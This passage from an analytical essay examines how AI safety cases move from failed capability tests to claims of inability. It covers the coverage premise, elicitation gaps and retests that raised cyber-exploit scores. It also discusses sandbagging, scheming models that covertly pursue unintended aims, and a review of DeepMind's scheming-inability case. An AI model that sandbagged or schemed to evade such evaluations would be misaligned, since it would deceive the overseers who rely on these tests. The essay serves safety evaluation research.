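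The problem is worse than these examples suggest, because a prompting strategy can be any rule for turning queries into inputs. One such rule is to write the correct answer into every prompt and ask the model to repeat it. If the background conditions include that rule, any model that can copy text can do any task whose answer fits in a prompt. The all-conditions claim would then be false for almost every model and written task.

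Their own proposal adds a condition. A model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds when that output is best explained by its being directed at the task. When the output is best explained this way, they say for short that the model "tries", without implying that it has intentions.

Evaluators can test whether a model is trying to add 23 and 34 by changing the input in two ways. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 is changed to 24, but not when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model told to output 57 fails the first test because it still answers 57 when the sum is 58. The model told to pick a random number is likely to fail the second because its answer may change when only the wording does.

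This rules out prompts that contain the answer, which also makes sense for safety because an attacker who already has the answer does not need the model.

Defining ability as what a model would succeed at if it tried prevents evaluators from mistaking refusals for inability. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model on human preferences mostly leaves its harmful capabilities intact and makes it less likely to try to use them. They admit that their account has trouble with a hypothetical model trained so well that no prompt could make it try. Many people would say that this model had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

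The proposal fits safety cases less well when a model has memorised a dangerous answer. A model that recites a dangerous recipe from its training data isn't trying to design anything, so its recitations don't show a general ability to design weapons. Harding and Sharadin can say that it has an ability specific to settings where memorised answers are enough. A safety case has to deny that ability too, because a memorised recipe works as well as one the model designed.

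### The last step of the protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn their analysis into a procedure for evaluators:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Run every query through the model.
4. Discard the outputs on which the model was not trying, using a test chosen in advance.
5. If there is some set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, it is able to do the task. If there is "no such set", it is not able.

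The first half of step 5 is sound. If the model reliably succeeds in one of the sets the evaluators tried, there is a set in which it reliably succeeds.

The second half depends on what "no such set" covers. If it means no such set among those the evaluators tried, the tests can support it, but it implies only that the model is unable in the tested-conditions sense. The definition of ability that the procedure is meant to apply isn't limited to tested conditions, since otherwise a model could gain an ability just because somebody ran another test. If "no such set" means none at all, the conclusion follows directly from the definition, but trying several sets doesn't establish the premise. So the step is valid if "no such set" and "not able" both cover the tested conditions or both cover all conditions, and invalid if the first covers only the tested conditions and the second covers all of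 them.

To support a threat-model claim with tests, evaluators must either try everything the actor could do or defend a coverage premise. Trying everything is occasionally realistic. Harding and Sharadin mention customer-service systems in which users choose from a fixed menu of questions and the company's software turns each choice into a prompt. Evaluators could test the whole menu. In an ordinary chat application, the user controls only the prompting strategy, but that still allows more prompts than anyone could test.

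The shortcut does little harm when researchers are comparing models, because a later success will correct the verdict, but a safety case has to support a decision before that correction.

### Unreliable success

Both of Harding and Sharadin's definitions require reliable success. To explain why, they imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any given text, including a proof of a hard theorem. If one possible success were enough for ability, UNIFORM would be able to do almost anything.

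But requiring reliable success also means that "cannot" can be true of a model that sometimes succeeds. Suppose "reliably" means at least half the time, and a model breaks into the test network in 2 per cent of attempts under the best conditions anyone could create. On the orthodox analysis, this model cannot break into the network, even though an attacker who can keep trying with it will probably get in.

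Harding and Sharadin notice the problem in a footnote. They write that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if there is "any situation" in which the model exhibits them, so the threshold for reliability has to depend on the capability. Taken literally, "any situation" would again count UNIFORM as capable. A very low threshold above zero avoids this. If UNIFORM chooses from 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular text of fifty tokens is one in 10²⁵⁰. A threshold of one success in a million attempts would count UNIFORM as unable and the model that breaks in 2 per cent of the time as able. When a single success could do great harm, a claim of inability should use a very low threshold like this and state it.

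Readers are unlikely to expect a high threshold, because in ordinary English "can't" seems to imply "won't". Boylan, in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, points out that it sounds odd to say "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will". Someone who reads that a model cannot break into a network will naturally infer that it won't, but on the reliability reading it still might.

The distinction between general and specific abilities helps explain the confusion. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, describes Susie, a small child who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. One lucky hit does not show that Susie can hit bullseyes in general. But Mandelkern argues that if she tries at three o'clock and succeeds, she was able to hit the bullseye then. An evaluator could likewise be right that a model lacks the general ability to break into networks, even though it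 is able to, and does, on one attempt in fifty.

### Kenny's darts player

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that ability is not a form of possibility. If it were, it should obey the usual laws of possibility, including the law that whatever happens is possible. But a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime, and Kenny thought such a player still lacks the ability to hit it.

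Another law is that if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible. Boylan adapts Kenny's darts example to show how this law seems to fail for ability. A player never misses the board, but often hits the bottom half when aiming for the top, and vice versa. The player can hit the board, which means hitting the top or the bottom. But it seems false that the player can hit the top, and just as false that the player can hit the bottom.

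As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a defender of the possibility view can give up the first law by adopting a weaker modal logic. That doesn't work for the second law, which is provable even in the weakest standard modal logic. The logician Mark Brown replied with an analysis that uses *sets* of possible worlds. Roughly, a person can do something if some set of worlds is open to them and they do it in every world in that set. When the darts player throws, the set contains worlds where the dart hits the top half of the board and worlds where it hits the bottom half. The dart hits the board in all of these worlds but doesn't hit the same half in all of them, so the player can hit the board but can't hit either half at will. Ability is still defined by possible worlds, but the second law no longer applies. The orthodox analysis of models has a similar structure, since it requires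 "some set of conditions" within which the model reliably succeeds.

In *Inexact Ability*, Loets instead defends the view that "able" expresses ordinary possibility, though we often hear it as "able to do intentionally". Most people can raise their voice by exactly 22.5 decibels, since they might happen to do so, but they can't do it intentionally. Ordinary possibility is the important sense for safety, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model controlled how it happened.

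Kenny's second point means that evaluators have to apply the threshold for "reliably" to the harmful outcome rather than to each route to it. Suppose there are ten routes into a network, and under the same conditions a model gets in by each of them in 8 per cent of attempts, never using two at once. If "reliably" means at least half the time, then for each route it is true that the model cannot reliably get in that way. Yet it gets in on 80 per cent of attempts. A red team that tests the routes one by one could therefore reach ten correct findings of inability for a model that usually succeeds.

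Participants may also be able to do together what none of them can do alone. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, defines a group as unable to ensure an outcome if, whatever its members do, the others could act in a way that prevents it. The outcome may still happen if the others don't act that way, as when a model that can't ensure a break-in gets in because the defenders forgot to install an update. In Wang's logic, if a group is unable to ensure something, so is each of its members, but the reverse does not hold. A model and a novice may each be unable to write a working piece of malware that they could write together. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what people can do *using* it, and leave the second question to another paper. The claim in Goemans and colleagues' template that an AI system "cannot uplift cyberattackers" is about what people can do using the system,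 so a test in which the model works alone leaves out the attackers.

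## Where does a safety case go from failed tests to inability?

A test in which the model works alone can be evidence about what attackers could do with it, but only if a further premise connects the two. Every other difference between the tests and the world needs such a premise too.

Let T be the set of conditions that the evaluators tested and C the set of conditions that matter for the decision. On the threat-model reading, C contains every condition that the actor could bring about. If m is the model and S(m, c) means that m succeeds under condition c, the inference is:

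1. ∀c ∈ T: ¬S(m, c). The model fails under every tested condition.
2. Therefore, ∀c ∈ C: ¬S(m, c). The model fails under every condition that matters.

If the evaluators tested everything in C, this is valid as it stands. Otherwise it needs the coverage premise:

- ∃c ∈ C: S(m, c) → ∃c ∈ T: S(m, c). If the model would succeed under some condition that matters, it would succeed under at least one tested condition.

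By line 1, the second half of this conditional is false. The first half must then be false too, which gives the conclusion.

Evaluators could cover all of C with a single test if they could find the most favourable condition in C and the model failed under it. Elicitation is an attempt to get close to that condition.

Once the model has failed every test, the coverage premise is true exactly when the conclusion is true. A developer who already believes that the model is too weak will therefore find the premise obvious, and needs reasons for it that don't depend on that belief. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this circular reasoning, in which a developer supports an inability claim with an evaluation whose designers had assumed that AI systems lack the ability.

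The formula also assumes the task stays the same, but evaluators test a proxy task. They therefore need another premise: if the model would succeed at the dangerous task under some condition in C, it would succeed at the proxy task under some condition in C. The coverage premise then extends the conclusion from C to T.

### The cyber template from the bottom up

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template from the top down, breaking each claim into more specific ones. They attached a *side-claim* to each breakdown, stating what must be true for the lower claims to establish the higher one. Reading the template upwards from the test score shows how much each step adds.

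| Step | What widens | Side-claim | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a score to a capability | Elicitation | There was no underelicitation | Records of the elicitation, independent review, fine-tuning results |
| From one evaluation setup to the proxy task in general | Setups | The chosen setups are adequate | Expert input |
| From the proxy task to a risk model | Tasks | The tasks and pass marks are adequate | Experiments with people, expert input |
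| From some risk models to all conventional attacks | Actors, methods and targets | The choice of risk models is justified | Outside risk modelling |
| From conventional attacks to all cyber risk | Kinds of attack, and time | Every attack is either conventional or novel | None, because they regard it as true by logic |

The safety case moves from "did not" to "cannot" at its bottom step. The claim about capability requires both that the system scored low and that the evaluators elicited its best performance. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep revising prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding until the gains diminish and, ideally, until no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement.

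That is a sensible stopping rule, but evaluators who follow it can say only that they know of no condition that works. The template lists reasons why one might still exist. People who find better scaffolding may keep it secret, and a state may fine-tune the model on a private database of vulnerabilities. The suggested remedy is a conservative threshold, so that a model somewhat more capable than the tests showed would still lack the dangerous capability.

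The next step is to generalize from the tested setup to others. In a human uplift experiment, people use the system through a chat window. Someone with technical skills could instead build an agent around the same system, and that agent might be more capable than the same person using a chat window. Failure in the chat experiment would not show that the agent would also fail.

In the step from proxy tasks to real attacks, the system has to fail only one of two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, which cover finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, presumably because an attack requires both. But an attacker who looks up a published vulnerability only needs help exploiting it, so a system that fails only at finding vulnerabilities might still be useful. Goemans and colleagues raise other doubts about this step, including commercial pressure on evaluators to choose tasks that the system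 does badly.

A *risk model* combines an actor, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who exploits vulnerabilities in a power grid. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the developer tests at least the "easiest", those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. The developer then reasons that a system that fails these tests is unlikely to succeed at anything harder. This inference relies on an order of difficulty that comes from experience with human attackers.

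At the top of the template, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks cannot be based on tests, because nobody can test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. It is based instead on plans to monitor for such attacks, revise the safety case and take the system offline in an emergency. These plans also deal with changes after release, but they don't show that there is anything the system is unable to do. A developer that has published the weights cannot take the system offline, since other people have copies. Goemans and colleagues note that even a developer who can shut a system down has strong incentives not to.

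### Three assumptions without evidence

Goemans and colleagues leave three side-claims as assumptions "unsupported by evidence". The first, which is in the table, is that conventional and novel attacks together make up all cyberattacks. The other two come deeper in the argument. One is that the tasks and the pass marks are the only aspects of the proxy tasks that need checking. The other is that the evaluators have identified all key sources of underelicitation, namely "prosaic" underelicitation and *sandbagging*, in which a system deliberately underperforms.

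Each of these is a claim that nothing is missing from a list. Barrett and colleagues call such statements "completeness claims" and recommend writing them out, so that every step is deductively valid and reviewers can see what the argument depends on.

Two of the lists have gaps. In Goemans and colleagues' list, an attack technique that researchers have published but no attacker has used is neither conventional nor novel. They say the two categories are opposites and so cover every attack, but they define conventional attacks as using techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as using methods that are currently unknown. Defining "novel" as "not conventional" would easily close the gap, although the monitoring would then have to cover more.

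The gap in the list of sources of underelicitation is harder to close. Prosaic underelicitation covers only shortfalls from what the actor could reasonably be foreseen to achieve. If an attacker discovers a way of prompting the model that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, then the evaluators' result was too low, but neither prosaic underelicitation nor sandbagging explains why. One could exclude such discoveries from C, but then the conclusion would cover only attackers who use foreseeable methods.

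One strength of the template is that readers can find these gaps. A report that goes straight from a score to "not capable" gives them no intermediate claim to dispute. The branch on novel attacks shows the difference. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises it for attaching evidence directly to the claim, with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

Barrett and colleagues sketch an example argument in which the developer detects any novel attack within one day, revises the safety case within five more, and takes the system offline within another, for a total of seven days. The total holds only if there are no delays between the stages, so they add a side-claim that there are none. A reviewer can then question whether a company would switch off a profitable product on schedule.

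### Barnett and Thiergart on what tests can show

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published two papers on these assumptions in the same month as the template. The first, *Declare and Justify* (2024), lists three assumptions behind evaluations of existing models: that the evaluators have considered all relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that the elicitation is adequate. These correspond closely to side-claims in the template. Barnett and Thiergart argue that if a developer cannot justify them, nobody should draw conclusions about the model's capabilities "beyond the specific tests", which leaves only the tested-conditions reading.

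They want regulation to require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If the justifications are inadequate, development should stop. Developers would then have to justify the coverage premise itself, and reporting more failed tests of the same kind wouldn't be enough.

Barnett and Thiergart require success at a proxy task to be *necessary* for success at the dangerous one, which is stricter than the template by Goemans and colleagues, which would also accept a proxy that is a strong predictor. A predictor that is good on average can still miss exceptions. For example, skill at capture-the-flag challenges may predict skill at breaking into networks, but a model that is poor at such challenges could still get in by guessing that nobody had changed a default password.

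In the second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. No matter how many failures they record, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation is the best possible. Someone may later improve the scaffolding or train the model further. A model that has most of the skills for a task may also learn a missing one from material in its prompt.

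They conclude that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That seems too sweeping for very weak models, where, as noted earlier, the AI Security Institute finds the template's argument good.

Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about evaluating for human misuse, at least in principle. Evaluators only have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses; they don't have to find the limit of what the model can do. Evaluators may have an advantage if they can fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training, while the public has only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short of this standard, and the advantage largely disappears if somebody steals or publishes the weights.

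An inability argument is supposed to work even without safeguards, but here the case for the coverage premise relies on the security that keeps attackers from getting the weights, which is itself a safeguard.

If an AI system pursues harmful aims on its own, evaluators would have to come close to the model's true limit, not just elicit more than a human attacker could, because the system might use abilities that no person had thought of eliciting. It might also cause harm by routes that don't require the skills tested in the proxy tasks. This undermines the template's reliance on "easiest" risk models, since what is easiest for a human attacker may not be easiest for the AI system. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to test for this robustly within the current approach.

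### Putting numbers on the steps

Goemans and colleagues note at the end of their paper that the claims in their template are binary. Once a developer has substantiated a claim, it counts as 100 per cent true. In practice a developer will be surer of some claims than of others. Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning each claim a probability and using these to work out how probable the top-level claim is.

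Barrett and colleagues tried this on the seven-day argument with Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases. The method defines the *doubt* about a claim as one minus its probability. Under one of its two rules, if a conclusion follows from several claims together, the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims. The fragment has seven components that need a probability. For 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, their doubts can total at most 5 per cent. Split equally, that is about 0.7 per cent each, so each component needs a probability of about 99.3 per cent. The other rule, which multiplies the probabilities, gives almost the same answer.

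The same arithmetic applies to the steps from tests to inability. Suppose a developer is certain of the test score and 95 per cent sure of each of the five side-claims in the table above. The doubts could then add up to 25 per cent, so the argument guarantees only 75 per cent confidence in its conclusion. The chance that the system is dangerous may still be lower than one in four, because a system can be too weak to do harm even if an argument for its weakness fails.

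Barrett and colleagues note that under these rules a more thorough case tends to get a lower score, because it has more claims. A developer who leaves a completeness claim out of the diagram gets a higher calculated confidence than one who states it, even though the argument depends on the claim either way.

It is also unclear where the probabilities should come from. Barrett and colleagues asked fifty instances of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to act as experts and estimate how likely the template's known weaknesses were to hold up. The average was 73 per cent for the worry that threat actors have better data for fine-tuning than the evaluators, and 19 per cent for the worry that a scheming model could get past fine-tuning. The estimates varied little across repeated runs, but this shows only that the model's answers tend to be consistent. The creators of Assurance 2.0 themselves say that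 the absolute figures mean little and are better suited to comparing arguments. Of 19 practitioners in a survey that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 viewed such methods negatively and one positively.

### A published case under review

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the argument, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests on proxy tasks showed Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

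Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing DeepMind's safety case, and report the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found "moderate confirmation" that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacks the stealth that matters in deployment. They reached a similar verdict on situational awareness. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reviewers rated the claim about the tests separately from the claim about deployment, which few safety cases do.

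The reviewers also found that some of the side-claims were missing and that DeepMind had not defined the case's scope. They could not tell whether "the model" included scaffolding, long-term memory and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Until someone defines these terms, C has no definite contents, and nobody can check whether the tests cover it.

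They attacked the premise about stealth with a counterexample. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, without anybody hiding anything. If an accident can do that much damage, a scheming model might not need top human-level stealth to do the same. (Their other example, a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital $460 million, falls short of their own threshold of $1 billion for severe harm.)

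In fairness to DeepMind, the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it to make one. The case may have been purely a research exercise.

### Keeping the claim up to date

The reviewers also objected that DeepMind's case did not justify how long it would remain valid. The case relies on the model lacking situational awareness, but the company has commercial reasons to increase that ability because it makes a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

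In a later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) invented a company that makes robots for shared workplaces and wants an AI coding agent, using another company's model, to write the robots' software. They chose to examine the risk of scheming partly because DeepMind's safety case was available as a potential "component" of the company's own. The company's tools, code and oversight would differ from Google's, so even a good coverage premise for Google's internal use would need a new defence for this company. Working through the example led them to revise the decision, the system and the safety justification.

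Plans for revising a safety case after release seem to be rare. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies for *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* and found that at most 10 per cent linked safety claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. Many did not specify how much their evidence covered or how recent it was. Lee and colleagues want each safety case to list the changes that would require a new assessment. They also say that claims about AI systems should be conditional, but one of their own example claims, "the model cannot perform X harmful capability", has no conditions.

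Feakins and colleagues object that developers present AI systems as safe because they "cannot find issues" with them at the point of deployment. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and firing birds into it is one check among many. They want AI safety cases to include decisions made during training, such as changing the training data to limit the system's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. Such decisions would give a developer a reason, independent of the failed tests, to expect the system to fail.

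### Is this just the problem of induction?

A scientist may object that this is the familiar problem of *external validity*, which is whether results hold outside the conditions of a study, and that any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones is inductive. Medical researchers face the same problem when they generalise from a drug trial, and they don't need modal logic to deal with it.

The coverage premise is a claim about external validity, and we cannot determine by logic whether it is true. Adding it to the argument doesn't strengthen the evidence. Anyone can make an inductive argument valid by adding the premise "if the evidence is like this, the conclusion is true", but the doubt then moves from the inference to the premise. A developer who leaves the premise out has not necessarily reasoned badly, since people often omit what they take for granted.

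Writing out the step from failed tests to inability lets people divide the doubt into parts and give each part to someone who can assess it. A security expert can judge whether capture-the-flag challenges resemble real attacks, but may not know whether fine-tuning has brought out everything the model can do. A general caveat such as "the results may not generalise" covers both doubts but leaves each specialist unsure what to check.

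The logical form also shows that this generalisation is more demanding than the usual one. A drug trial supports a conclusion about the average effect on similar patients, which a few exceptions don't refute. An inability argument has a conclusion about *every* condition in C, and attackers look for exceptions. Suppose that C contains a thousand conditions and the model succeeds under exactly one of them. Evaluators who test fifty at random have a 95 per cent chance of missing it. They may rightly conclude from a representative sample that success is rare, but an attacker with time to try all thousand conditions will find the one that works. To support the coverage premise, evaluators therefore need a reason to think that they would have found the conditions that work best, which a representative sample alone doesn't provide.

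## Have findings of inability been overturned by testing the same model differently?

Several published retests have found a condition that worked after others had failed. In the clearest of them, a model that had failed succeeded with the same weights after testers changed the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts or the computing budget. Such a retest can overturn a finding about a test without overturning the conclusion drawn from it, so it helps to check both in each case.

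### CyberSecEval 2 and Naptime

In April 2024, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues tested language models for Meta on small programs with security flaws (*CyberSecEval 2*). Software generated most of the programs at random, so that no model could have memorised the answers. In the "buffer overflow" tests, the model had to write an input too long for the memory reserved for it, so that the excess overwrote a nearby number. The model scored 0.5 for changing the number at all and 1 for changing it to a value in the required range. Most models scored 0, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

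Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown security flaws, objected to how the tests posed the task. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with only the answer. It could not reason first or try an input and see what happened, whereas human researchers guess, test and guess again. Glazunov and Brand reran the tests in a framework called Naptime, which gave the model a code browser, a debugger and the programming language Python. Each attempt could run to sixteen steps, and the software automatically checked whether the answer worked.

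They first repeated Meta's original prompt and got 0.02 for GPT-4 Turbo, close to the published 0.05. This helped rule out an update to the weights as the explanation for any later improvement. They then varied the framework and the number of attempts separately. The scores below are for the buffer overflow tests, and the columns for twenty attempts give the score of the best one.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
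|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

People often describe this result as a rise from 5 per cent to 100 per cent. Part of that rise came from taking the best of several attempts instead of a single one, but most came from the Naptime framework, since GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with it on a single attempt. With the original prompt, even twenty attempts produced only partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 however many more they made. Evaluators who had only repeated the original test would have seen an apparent limit at half the score the same model could reach with a debugger.

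In a second set of tests, the model had to crash a program. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but not all of the gain came from better elicitation. Glazunov and Brand had added a tool that detects memory errors, which made crashes easier to reproduce, and this alone doubled the score for a single attempt to 0.32. They also noticed that some of the programs had an unintended weakness that made them very easy to crash. When they removed it, the score of 0.76 fell to 0.55, which shows that a retest can overstate what a model can do.

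The retest overturned the finding that GPT-4 Turbo could not do the buffer overflow tests, but not Meta's broader conclusion. Glazunov and Brand thought "substantial progress is still needed" before such tools could matter much to working security researchers. The test programs always contain a flaw, and the model always reaches it by the same route, whereas much of the real work is deciding where to look.

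Stein-Perlman (2025) writes in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, but Meta's reasoning that its tests had ruled them out was "totally wrong". This is a little harsh on Bhatt and colleagues, who wrote "aren't likely" and were presenting a set of tests, not a safety case. But failure at the proxy task was their evidence that the models were too weak for real attacks. Once GPT-4 Turbo passed the task, that evidence was gone and the conclusion needed a new argument. The conclusion was probably still true. Real attacks may be much harder than the proxy task, so passing it didn't show that the model could carry one out.

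### Two scores for one Claude model

Glazunov and Brand ran both the old test and the new one, so they could say what had changed. Identifying the changes is harder when two organisations test the same model separately.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built a set of research engineering tasks called RE-Bench. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the starting solution it was given, and 1 means it matched a human expert. In the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported an average of 0.24 on modified versions of four of these tasks, "well below human performance". According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic got 0.21 from the previous model, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, while METR had already got 0.51 from it on the same four tasks. The two evaluators' scores for the same model therefore differed by 0.30, about ten times the 0.03 difference between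 Anthropic's scores for the two models.

Anthropic warned in the system card that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's. Some of the gap may come from the modifications to the tasks, in which case the two organisations ran slightly different tests. Stein-Perlman assumes Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, allows that there might be a good reason for this, and thinks the company should explain it. The two scores alone don't show why they differ.

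It's also unclear whether a higher score would have changed Anthropic's decision. Anthropic was checking whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could dramatically speed up AI research, and it ruled this out for any model that "cannot perform" a broad range of programming jobs that take a person two to eight hours. RE-Bench was only part of the evidence. The model also solved 23 per cent of a set of hard programming tasks, against a threshold of 50 per cent, and removed duplicates from data successfully in 4 of 30 trials (13 per cent), against a threshold of 20 per cent. Even METR's 0.51 is only about halfway to the expert's score. But METR tested the older model, so these figures don't show what Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored if METR had tested it.

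Evaluators sometimes change a score without giving the model new tools or instructions. Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind first published a score of about 0.15 on its only evaluation of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Both figures can be right. The first applies to a user who has to accept the model's first answer, while the second is closer to what a user can get by running the model several times and keeping the best result. The second figure is usually the relevant one for a claim about an attacker.

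### Letting the model work for longer

The largest recent retests have varied the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write before the evaluators stop it. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published one in March 2026, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. They let models work on private cyber tasks for far longer than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular, and recorded the point at which each successful attempt succeeded.

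AISI could then use one set of attempts to work out what it would have reported with any smaller budget. If a model solves a task after 30 million tokens, evaluators with a limit of 10 million would have recorded the same attempt as a failure, with no change to the weights, prompt or tools. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

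At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. The weakest attacker listed by Goemans and colleagues, the "Technical Non-Expert", has up to $1,000, enough for about a hundred average attempts. Such an attacker would also need suitable scaffolding, such as the software AISI used to compress the record of a long attempt so that the model could keep track of what it had done. But money would not be an obstacle, so a claim that "the model cannot do this", based on a 10-million-token limit, could be false even on the threat-model reading and for the least well-funded attacker.

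AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, extends the work to more models and subjects. It measures, among other things, a model's *time horizon*, here the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. On the cyber tasks, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 10 million would probably have recorded only failures, however many times they repeated the test.

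AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. A small fixed budget therefore causes failures on the longest tasks first, and a serious cyberattack is likely to be a long task.

ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI kept its earlier limit of 2.5 million tokens so that results would be comparable. Without the limit, it reports, the models succeeded so often that time horizons became "impossible to calculate". A shared limit is useful for ranking models, but a failure within it does not show that a model is unable to do the task.

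AISI says its March samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates. It also mentions METR results suggesting that some software engineering tasks may not benefit in the same way.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A dispute about puzzles shows how hard it can be to tell whether a retest has overturned a finding. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025) reported Apple's tests of "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. The paper concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities"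 and suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers". Although the puzzles posed no danger, the inference from failed tests to a general inability is the same as in a safety case.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the tests had measured how much text the models could output. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, which would take more than 300,000 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. Apple allowed at most 64,000. Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, and reports "very high accuracy" from four models, though with few trials. Apple had tested only one of the four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the results for the other three are not retests of the same weights.

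Claude's success refutes Apple's finding if the task was to solve the puzzle by any means, because the model succeeded once Lawsen changed a condition. If the task was to list every move without a mistake, the finding stands, because writing a program is a different task. Shojaee and colleagues defend the narrower task in a revised version of their paper. They excluded tools because they wanted to study reasoning. Someone assessing a dangerous ability can't exclude tools, because an attacker could use a program the model writes.

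Lawsen's point about length also can't explain why the models began to fail at around eight disks, where the 255-move solution fits easily within the limit. Lawsen concedes that the failures start well before the limit and suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. But Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40, and stopping early would leave the list unfinished rather than produce a wrong move.

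Other researchers then tested the explanation directly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes Tower of Hanoi tests with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer ran out of space, so length was not the main problem. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still had difficulty at around eight disks. Apple hadn't tested that model, so this is indirect evidence about the models Apple did test. On the narrower task, Apple's finding has held up fairly well.

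Lawsen was clearly right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Apple had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, so the models would fail at them under any conditions, as would anyone else. Apple has since removed these puzzles and says the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards anyway.

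Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved River Crossing with a hundred pairs and a boat for four. The puzzle is easy at any size with a boat that large, so this is not a dramatic reversal. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The revised Apple paper gives a plainer example of a changed condition. In Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, DeepSeek-R1's performance collapsed at four blocks when Apple set the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it pick the most likely next token every time. With ordinary sampling, in which the choice is partly random, its performance didn't collapse until thirty blocks. Evaluators who had tested only at zero would have greatly underestimated the model's limit.

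### Retests that changed little

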